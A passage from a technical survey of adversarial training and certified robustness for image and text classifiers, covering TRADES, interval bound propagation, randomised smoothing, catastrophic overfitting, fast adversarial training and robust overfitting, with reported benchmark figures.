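BETA did better as a test: on nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of it gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. AutoAttack already includes an attack that, like BETA, aims at one wrong class at a time, and that attack came equally close with the same number of steps. These results support aiming at individual classes when measuring robustness, but give no reason to prefer BETA to the existing attack.

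### TRADES

Another line of theory keeps one game but changes what both players optimise. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a classifier with labels +1 and −1 that predicts the sign of a score s(x). An adversary succeeds on an example either because the classifier was already wrong or because a correctly classified input lies within reach of the decision boundary, where the score is zero. These cases do not overlap, so

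robust error = natural error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. It does not matter which label is correct on the other side of the boundary, only that the prediction changes there. This suggests a training loss with one term for accuracy and one for stability:

min over θ of E [ L(s(x), y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of L(s(x), s(x + δ)) ]

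L compares the prediction with the label in the first term, and the predictions on the clean and changed inputs in the second. The weight β sets how much the second term, which measures stability, counts. Zhang and colleagues call the method TRADES and write the weight as 1/λ. The stability term uses no labels, so one can also compute it on unlabelled data.

TRADES runs the inner search with PGD, starting from the input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Without the noise, the search would start at δ = 0, where the two predictions are the same, and it would never move because the stability term is at its minimum and has zero gradient.

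The proof of the bound behind the loss treats the natural error and the boundary error separately. A classical result on surrogate losses limits how far the natural error can exceed its best achievable value, given how far the average surrogate loss exceeds its own. For the boundary error, suppose x lies within ε of the boundary. Then some allowed x′ has a score that is zero or opposite in sign to s(x), so s(x)s(x′) ≤ 0. If a surrogate φ is at least 1 at zero and for all negative numbers, it is at least 1 at s(x)s(x′). The average of its maximum over x′ is therefore at least the boundary error. The logistic loss meets this condition in base 2, where it equals 1 at zero, but not with natural logarithms, where it equals 0.69.

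Zhang and colleagues also prove that no bound of this form can be tighter for every data distribution at once, but the bound may still be loose on real data. They trained a network to separate 1s from 3s in MNIST and found that the two sides of the inequality differed by about 0.006, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was itself about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds. The loss that people use for many classes also departs from the theorem, because it moves β outside the surrogate and drops the function that converts excess loss into excess error, and Zhang and colleagues call this version of the algorithm heuristic.

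### What the bound implies about accuracy

Lowering one of the two errors can raise the other, although the split does not imply that it must. Zhang and colleagues give an example of this conflict, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. The classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half of the inputs and an adversary cannot change its predictions, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

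The perturbation set in this example is too large for the task, because an allowed change can move an input into a stripe where the correct label is different. If every input of one class were more than 2ε from every input of the other, a classifier could label each input by its nearest class and have zero natural and robust error. When networks lose accuracy on data separated like this, the cause must lie in the training data, the network or the search, and the bound can't be used to tell which.

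Experiments with β show a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, and its size depends strongly on the task. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 44.7% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β from 1 to 5 added 6.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, raising β from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

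With β = 6 and a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and it won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. In the later comparison in the table above, where both methods used ResNet-18 and kept their best checkpoints, TRADES scored a point below PGD training. A single weight that trades accuracy for robustness is useful in practice, but the bound that motivated it is weak evidence that TRADES must beat the standard objective.

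### Lower and upper bounds on the inner maximum

TRADES, BETA and standard adversarial training all estimate the inner maximum by search, which gives only a lower bound on it. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, attacked an MNIST network with ten steps of PGD and measured 87.33% robust accuracy. When they chose the length of each step by testing several, with nothing else changed, accuracy fell to 86.09%.

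A more extensive search can also miss adversarial examples. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an 8 that a small network classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, found a version that the network labelled as a 2.

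Relaxation gives an upper bound on the robust loss. It computes a simple region that contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set, along with some it cannot. The worst point in this region is therefore at least as bad as the true worst case. If the true class scores highest everywhere in the region, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the prediction may still be robust, because the points where another class scores higher may be outputs the network cannot produce on that set.

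An exact answer would close the gap between the two bounds, but finding one takes a lot of computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Exact verifiers repeatedly split the problem into smaller ones and bound each by relaxation, and they often run out of time on hard instances.

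### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit in the network, and computes each layer's intervals from those of the layer before. For a linear layer with weights W and offset b, it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and radius r:

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function such as ReLU needs only its values at the two ends of the interval.

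In the linear example, the input (1, 0.5) gives a centre of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the limit of 0.1 gives a radius of 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. The score must therefore lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Every score in this range is positive, so the prediction has a certificate. The bound is exact because the adversary's best change lowers the score to 1.2, so the upper bound on the loss equals the robust loss of 0.263.

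A second layer can make the interval bounds loose. Suppose a network computes two hidden units, h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁, and outputs h₁ − h₂. Both units stay positive here, so ReLUs leave them unchanged and the output equals x₁ − x₂, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The intervals are 1.2 to 1.8 for h₁ and 0.9 to 1.1 for h₂, so interval arithmetic gives 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 as the lowest output and 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9 as the highest. Reaching 0.1 would require x₁ to be small in h₁ and large in h₂ at once. With a limit of 0.15 per coordinate, the true output is still at least 0.2, but the computed interval starts at −0.1, so interval arithmetic fails to certify an input that no adversary within that limit can exploit.

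This error compounds across layers. For example, a layer with no activation might turn a pair of values (a, b) into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two such layers return the original pair, and so do ten. But the interval radius grows by a factor of √2 at every layer, because |W| discards the minus sign that makes the terms cancel, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times too wide.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

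Interval bounds are almost useless on an ordinary deep network, but Gowal and colleagues found that training can adapt the network to the bounds. They take the lowest score the bounds allow for the true class and the highest for every other class, compute the cross-entropy of these scores, and minimise a mixture of this pessimistic loss and the loss on the clean input. The pessimistic loss is an explicit function of the weights, so backpropagation gives its gradient without an inner search and the error that search would introduce. However, the network has to satisfy a requirement stricter than robustness.

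Two details made the method work. Combining the final linear layer and the subtraction of one class's score from another's into a single linear step avoids a needless loss of precision like the one above. Training also has to start with a perturbation size of zero and increase it slowly, while shifting weight from the clean loss to the pessimistic one.

The bounds became surprisingly tight. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, intervals alone gave an upper bound of 8.21% on the error, and a slow exact solver lowered it to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. Both methods count images they fail to resolve as errors. The best earlier certified errors were 19.32% on MNIST and 78.22% on CIFAR-10, from a method with a more precise relaxation. That method took two minutes per pass through the MNIST data, compared with 3.5 seconds for intervals and 8.5 seconds for PGD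 training with seven steps. The cruder interval bound gave better results and was fast enough for extensive tuning, while the more precise method was too slow for it.

Certification was harder at larger scale. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and changes of at most 1/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.1% of images, using a network that classified only 16.0% of clean images correctly. A network trained with PGD correctly classified 48.5% of clean images and 30.0% under attack.

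### From pixels to word substitutions

For text, the perturbation set is a list of permitted substitutes for each word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows an adversary to replace every word in an input with one of up to eight words of similar meaning, as long as a language model does not rate the result much less likely. The median film review in the IMDB collection then has 10³¹ permitted versions, and one review has 10²⁷¹. These are too many to test individually, but interval bound propagation can bound the loss over all of them in one pass.

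The method represents each word as a vector and finds the smallest box containing the vectors of a word and its permitted substitutes. Suppose "good", "fine" and "decent" have the vectors (1.0, 0.2), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The box runs from 0.8 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. These bounds then pass through the network as they do for images.

Most points in the box don't correspond to any word. That was a problem for searches over embeddings, but it only makes an upper bound looser. A bound over the whole box still holds for every permitted word, because the box contains them all.

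Text models also contain operations that the image networks lacked. To bound the product of two uncertain values, Jia and colleagues took the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the product lies between −4 and 8. For softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and appears in attention layers, a probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. These rules let them bound recurrent networks and an early attention model. They also trained a layer that moves the word vectors so that boxes fit them more closely.

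Under a search for harmful substitutions, certified training gave 75% accuracy on both IMDB and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The share of inputs with certificates cannot be higher than this. Ordinary training gave 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI, and adding random substitutions to the training data gave 35% and 71%. The case for certified training is therefore much stronger on long inputs. On SNLI the adversary can change only one of the two sentences, which usually allows far fewer combinations than a film review, so random examples plausibly covered the set fairly well.

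*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same idea to swapped characters as well as synonyms. It starts with a simplex, a shape whose corners are the permitted substitutions, instead of a box. A linear function on a simplex takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. For a unit that adds the two coordinates in the example above, the three words give 1.2, 1.3 and 1.0, so its range is 1.0 to 1.3, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the box.

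With either shape, the bounds can still widen in later layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a pre-trained language encoder much deeper than the models of Jia and colleagues, and obtained no usable certificate because the intervals grew exponentially with depth. This seriously limits the use of interval bounds for language, where nearly all current models are deeper than BERT.

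### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without tracking the perturbation through the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original classifier predicts most often. Earlier, training on noisy images barely helped against adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing also adds noise during prediction, and its guarantee applies to the new classifier's output.

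If an adversary changes the input slightly, the noisy copies of the original and changed inputs still overlap heavily, so the leading class can lose only a limited share of the votes. Suppose that class wins with probability at least p > 1/2 under noise with standard deviation σ. Then no change with Euclidean length below σ Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this bound is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

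The method's main attraction is that the formula does not depend on the network's depth. However, its certificates are statistical, because p is estimated from samples and there is a small chance of overstating it. The sampling also makes each certificate slow to compute. *RRISE* (2026) addresses the slowness by computing radii for a set of images in advance and training a second model to estimate the radius for new ones.

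The guarantee is better suited to limits on Euclidean distance than to limits per pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3072 ε, or about 55ε. A radius of 0.58 therefore covers changes of only about 2.7/255 per pixel, and covering changes of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74.

In text, one can smooth over random word substitutions or over a model's internal representations. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* smooths over the representations and reports certificates for 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. An earlier method that randomised the words lost much more accuracy on unaltered text, dropping from 96% to 82%, to gain some robustness.

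### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

For images with per-pixel perturbation limits, interval training is still the leading approach, usually combined with search. Two current methods are SABR and MTL-IBP. SABR runs PGD to find a promising point, then propagates a small box around it instead of the full perturbation set. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss at the point PGD finds and the pessimistic interval loss. Unlike the plain interval loss, neither training loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the certificates come from an exact verifier run after training.

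Kaulen and colleagues tuned these methods and plain interval training in the same way, then compared them. The table shows the highest certified accuracies they list beside those from *CTBench*, a benchmark Mao and colleagues published in 2025. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Images and limit per pixel | *CTBench*, 2025 (%) | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.90 (98.74) | 94.00 (98.52) |
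| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41 (78.82) | 64.54 (79.87) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41 (54.28) | 35.35 (50.98) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73 (35.97) | 30.67 (39.75) |

Since the work of Gowal and colleagues in 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 50% to over 64% at a perturbation limit of 2/255, but only from 32% to 35% at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues find that plain interval training, when properly tuned, is still among the best methods at 8/255, and they conclude that progress there has stalled.

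Even these figures probably overstate the share of new images that would receive a certificate, although the certificates are still valid for the images tested. Researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their numbers would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, every method did worse.

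The strongest CIFAR-10 network in the BETA comparison kept 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the best certified figure of 35%. Part of the difference arises because attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound, so an unknown attack could lower the 70.69% and a better verifier could raise the 35%. But loose verification cannot explain much of the gap. The interval and exact results of Gowal and colleagues differed by only half a point at 8/255. On ImageNet, their certified network misclassified 90.9% of images under PGD, close to the certified limit of 93.9%, so it got most of the images without certificates wrong under attack.

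The larger drawback of interval training is that it lowers clean accuracy. To keep the intervals narrow, the weights must avoid the cancellations that let ordinary networks represent fine distinctions. At 8/255, the certified networks in the table classify only 51% to 54% of clean images correctly, and their certified accuracy cannot exceed this. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified 84% of clean images correctly and 44% under attack.

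Size and data account for much of the remaining difference. The network that reached 70.69% has 70 layers, and its developers trained it with additional images from a generative model, while Kaulen and colleagues used a standard seven-layer network. Gowal and colleagues found exact verification too slow even for a ten-layer network on ImageNet. The most robust image classifiers therefore have a well-tested upper bound on robust accuracy but no useful lower bound.

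## Image experiments on the inner search

The robustness of an adversarially trained classifier depends on how close the inner search gets to the worst input. Researchers have tested this mostly on small images, with a limit on how much each pixel can change.

### Many maxima with similar losses

In an early large test in 2017, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set, and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Yet the searches ended at different points, about as far apart as points drawn at random from the set. The loss dipped between pairs of these maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

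If all the local maxima are about equally high, a search that climbs to the nearest one does almost as well as a search of the whole set. Mądry and colleagues therefore used a single random start per example in training, since the next pass through the data would use a new one. They also conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

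They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist. Failing to find such maxima with random restarts is weak evidence against them. If only one in a million starting points leads to such a maximum, 100,000 random starts will miss it about nine times in ten.

### The first robust networks

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network with their seven-step PGD search at 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. So for at least 4% of the test images, the 20-step search found an adversarial example that the seven-step search missed.

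The MNIST experiments used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD test. An ordinary network with 99.2% clean accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. Restarts still mattered, as robust accuracy against 40 steps fell from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20. Different maxima may have similar losses, but a small difference can decide whether the prediction is wrong.

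A good search does not help if the network is too small. The smallest MNIST network had convolutional layers of two and four filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. Small networks like this could learn the digits by ordinary training, but they predicted the same class for every image when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack.

Training against FGSM also failed when the limit was large. The networks fitted the FGSM examples but did poorly on clean images and had no robustness against PGD. At smaller limits, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same inputs as PGD. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar failure on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues had trained a network against a one-step attack. The network resisted that attack, but a multi-step attack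 broke it completely.

### Gradient masking

The outer step lowers the loss only at the inputs that the search returns. Training may achieve this by making the model classify correctly throughout the perturbation set. It may instead change the loss surface so that the search returns an input the model classifies correctly and misses nearby inputs that it misclassifies. Researchers call this second outcome gradient masking.

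Suppose that, in the FGSM direction, the loss is 0.2 at the original image, rises to 2.0 halfway to the perturbation limit and falls to 0.1 at the limit. FGSM takes one full step to the limit, so the training loss is 0.1 even though the robust loss is at least 2.0. PGD with steps a quarter as long would reach the peak in two steps.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, cite earlier work that found that failed networks have higher losses partway along the FGSM step than at its end. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran PGD on a failed network and a robust one. On the robust network, PGD changed most pixels by close to the maximum allowed, while on the failed one it changed more of them by smaller amounts.

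The training loss falls whether the model becomes robust or only masks its gradients, so it cannot be used to detect masking. One check is to attack the model with examples built on another network, since these don't depend on the model's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues used a separately trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network. Seven-step PGD examples from the copy left accuracy at 64.2%, whereas the same attack run directly on the network lowered it to 50.0%. If the network's gradients had been badly misleading, one would expect the direct attack to lower accuracy less than the examples from the copy did.

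### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can work for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then collapse, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so the one-step search found nearly as high a loss as PGD. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing only with FGSM would have suggested that robustness had doubled.

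Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training that BETA mostly avoided. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes robust overfitting as gradual and catastrophic overfitting as a sudden fall to near zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the loss function becoming less linear around each image. They measured the cosine similarity between the input gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. If the loss is linear throughout the set, the cosine is 1 and FGSM finds the exact maximum. The average cosine fell sharply when the collapse occurred. The same failure occurred in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter could make the loss strongly non-linear, so the collapse does not require a deep network.

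*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, the search starts to return a few inputs with lower loss than the original image. This may explain why the failure is so abrupt. Once FGSM returns harmless points, training on them does not correct the harmful ones, and the loss surface can become more curved without raising the training loss.

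Researchers have not agreed on a deeper cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a model learns to respond to a trigger pattern planted in its training data. Both accounts are compatible with the loss of linearity, which describes how the loss surface changes during training but not why.

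### Random starts and other remedies

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could produce robust models if the attack started from a random point in the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, FGSM training from the unperturbed image ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. With a random start and a step of 10/255, accuracy was 46.06%. When they raised the step to 16/255, which always moves each pixel to the limit of its allowed change, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

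One suggested explanation for why random starts help is that they vary the training examples. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly the full limit, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on ten-step PGD examples with every pixel pushed to its full limit, which removed the intermediate changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the added variety was unnecessary, at least with a multi-step search.

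Their own explanation is that a random start makes the changes smaller. With a limit of ε and a step of α, they show that the average squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With ε = 8 and α = 10 this comes to 50.5, so the typical change is about 7.1 instead of 8, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. They then trained using plain FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no random start. When they stopped each run before any collapse, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255. This is strong evidence that the length of the change matters more than the randomness.

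It also explains why random starts only raise the perturbation limit at which FGSM training fails. Plain FGSM training worked up to a limit of 6/255, and random starts extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was again zero. At 16/255, even with early stopping, FGSM training with random starts reached 22.24% accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

Other remedies act on the loss surface or watch for the collapse:

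- GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point disagree. It prevented the collapse at larger limits, but the penalty is itself a function of gradients, so training must backpropagate twice.
- Early stopping runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and halts if accuracy suddenly drops. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.86% robust accuracy from plain FGSM training this way.
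- Abnormal-example regularisation, from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, penalises the inputs whose loss the search lowered by mistake.
- Adaptive searches change the length or number of steps during training. *SORA* (2026) lists versions that choose the step length by reinforcement learning or from the gradient's similarity to the starting noise.

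Tsiligkaridis and Roberts adapt the number of steps using the Frank-Wolfe attack, which returns a weighted average of the signed gradients along its path. A pixel changes by the maximum allowed amount if its gradient keeps the same sign, but the contributions cancel if the sign flips. For example, if two steps have equal weight and half the pixels flip, the change is 71% of its maximum length. A short change therefore indicates a curved loss surface. Their method adds two steps when the average length falls below a threshold and halves the number of steps when it is above. In their experiments, two steps were enough to detect the collapse, even though the two-step attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

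### The cost of each inner step

With a K-step search, each update takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training. On ImageNet, one group used 128 processors to train against a 30-step attack, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

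Shafahi and colleagues cut this cost with Free adversarial training. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also give the gradient for the input at almost no extra cost, so the method uses one pass for both players:

1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss, and update δ by a full step in the direction of the input gradient's sign, clipping it to the limit.
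3. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry δ over to the next batch as its starting point.
4. Divide the number of passes through the data by m, so the total number of updates stays the same.

The input gradient is computed with the weights before the update, so δ is always one step out of date. Danskin's theorem doesn't directly justify this procedure because it requires a maximiser for the current weights. Free training still worked well on CIFAR-10 with m = 8, taking 785 minutes and reaching 46.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 45.53% for seven-step PGD training. With m = 2, it reached only 33.41%. On ImageNet at 4/255, Free training reached 31.8% under 100-step PGD, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long.

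Wong and colleagues argued that fast one-step training with random starts was better still. It needs two passes per update but far fewer updates. They also borrowed two methods that speed up ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same network and borrowed methods in each row. For Free training, each repeat of a batch counts towards the number of epochs.

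| Method | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Minutes | Clean (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 105 | 40 | 68.8 | 82.46 | 50.69 |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 13 | 96 | 20.9 | 78.38 | 46.18 |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 25 | 30 | 12.2 | 83.81 | 46.06 |

The time per epoch scales almost exactly with the number of passes. Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training is as effective as PGD training, but this holds only in comparison with the older published PGD result of about 46%. When both used the same training methods, PGD was 4.6 points more robust.

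Most of the speedup also came from the borrowed methods. The original PGD code, which used a larger network, took 4,966 minutes on their hardware. With the borrowed methods and the smaller network, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. Replacing PGD with one-step training cut the time to 6.3 minutes. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, one-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours, and Free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

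Wong and colleagues also checked that the one-step networks' robustness was not due to gradient masking. They trained small MNIST networks at a limit of 0.3 and tested them at 0.1 with an exact verifier, which proved 96.8% of images robust for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. This is much stronger evidence than any attack could give, but the verifier could not finish in reasonable time at 0.3 or on larger images.

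### Efficient training in 2026

Comparisons between efficient methods are hard to trust when each paper uses its own network and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times for 100 epochs, with the same network and no extra data. The table below shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. Weight averaging, in the first row, means using a running average of the weights from training. They also applied it to the efficient methods.

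| Method | Clean (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 54.63 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 | 53.12 | 48.64 | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 52.87 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| Free | 75.20 | 48.83 | 44.34 | 1,979 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
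| SSAT | 84.80 | 51.46 | 38.33 | 2,121 |

The best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD and take about 40% as long. NuAT penalises predictions that change between nearby inputs, and LIET removes label information from training. Pan and Yao both helped to develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful. FGSM-RS-CS, which makes training converge more smoothly, is the fastest and scores less than two points below PGD.

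Stability is a bigger concern than average robustness. Over three runs, FGSM with random starts had a standard deviation of 5.3 points in AutoAttack accuracy, even though Pan and Yao used held-out images to choose each run's best checkpoint. NuAT nearly matched PGD on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 10.2% and PGD reached 19.8%. LIET reached 19.9% on Tiny ImageNet in 40% of the time PGD took.

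The choice of attack can still change the ranking. LIET beats PGD training under the 50-step attack but loses to it under AutoAttack. SSAT, which adjusts the length of the FGSM step, drops 13 points between the 50-step attack and AutoAttack, while PGD training drops less than four. Masking could explain such a large drop, but AutoAttack also uses other loss functions and a gradient-free random search, so the drop alone does not identify the cause.

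### How far PGD can stand in for other attacks

The exact verifier directly measures how often PGD misses an adversarial example that exists. On the small PGD-trained MNIST network, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, robust accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% under verification, so PGD overstated robustness by about one point. Nobody has a comparable figure for the large CIFAR-10 networks. AutoAttack lowers the PGD result on them by several points, but it may also miss some adversarial examples.

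Liang and colleagues give a reason to expect such misses. They found that changing the attack algorithm, the loss or the distance measure changes the pattern of perturbation, such as how many pixels are altered. A network trained with PGD under one distance measure may resist only the patterns used in its training.

These experiments support a limited form of Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. Within small sets of continuous changes, a short gradient search finds inputs with high enough loss to be useful for training, and stronger gradient attacks find inputs with only somewhat higher loss. The conjecture does not cover adversaries who search without gradients or make changes outside the set, and a network with low loss against PGD may still be vulnerable to them.

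## Image experiments on new data, other perturbations and scale

Even with a perfect inner search, adversarial training lowers the robust loss only on the training images and only for changes in the chosen perturbation set. A classifier in use receives new images, and an attacker may use changes outside that set.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network reached 56.8% accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255. By the end of training this had fallen to 48.6%, although the robust loss on the training images was still dropping. Ordinary training rarely overfits like this, and people usually train for as long as they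 can.

The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images and limit per pixel | Best robust accuracy during training (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

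The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train publicly released models. The final ImageNet result varied by about nine points over the last five epochs, so the size of that fall is uncertain. When perturbations were limited by Euclidean distance, the fall on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

A weak inner search can't explain the gap between training and test images, because PGD attacked both. The network had learned to resist PGD on its training images but not on new ones.

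The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues trained an 18-layer network and held out 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, almost the same as the 53.3% of the best checkpoint in the run.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. TRADES had reported 56.6% with a checkpoint from partway through training, but it fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture under a similar 20-step attack. Much of the progress that papers had claimed over PGD training by 2020 therefore came from when training stopped.

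Other standard remedies did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. Weight decay finished at 44.8%, mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) at 50.9%, and cutout (which hides a patch of each image) at 51.2%. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves with lower peaks. Larger networks reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards. Adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, was the only clear improvement and raised the best checkpoint to 59.8%.

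### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging smooths out the late updates. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the choice of loss and the use of averaging made a large difference when networks trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and a smaller one when they also trained on synthetic images. However, the runs with averaging lasted 400 epochs and the others 100, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

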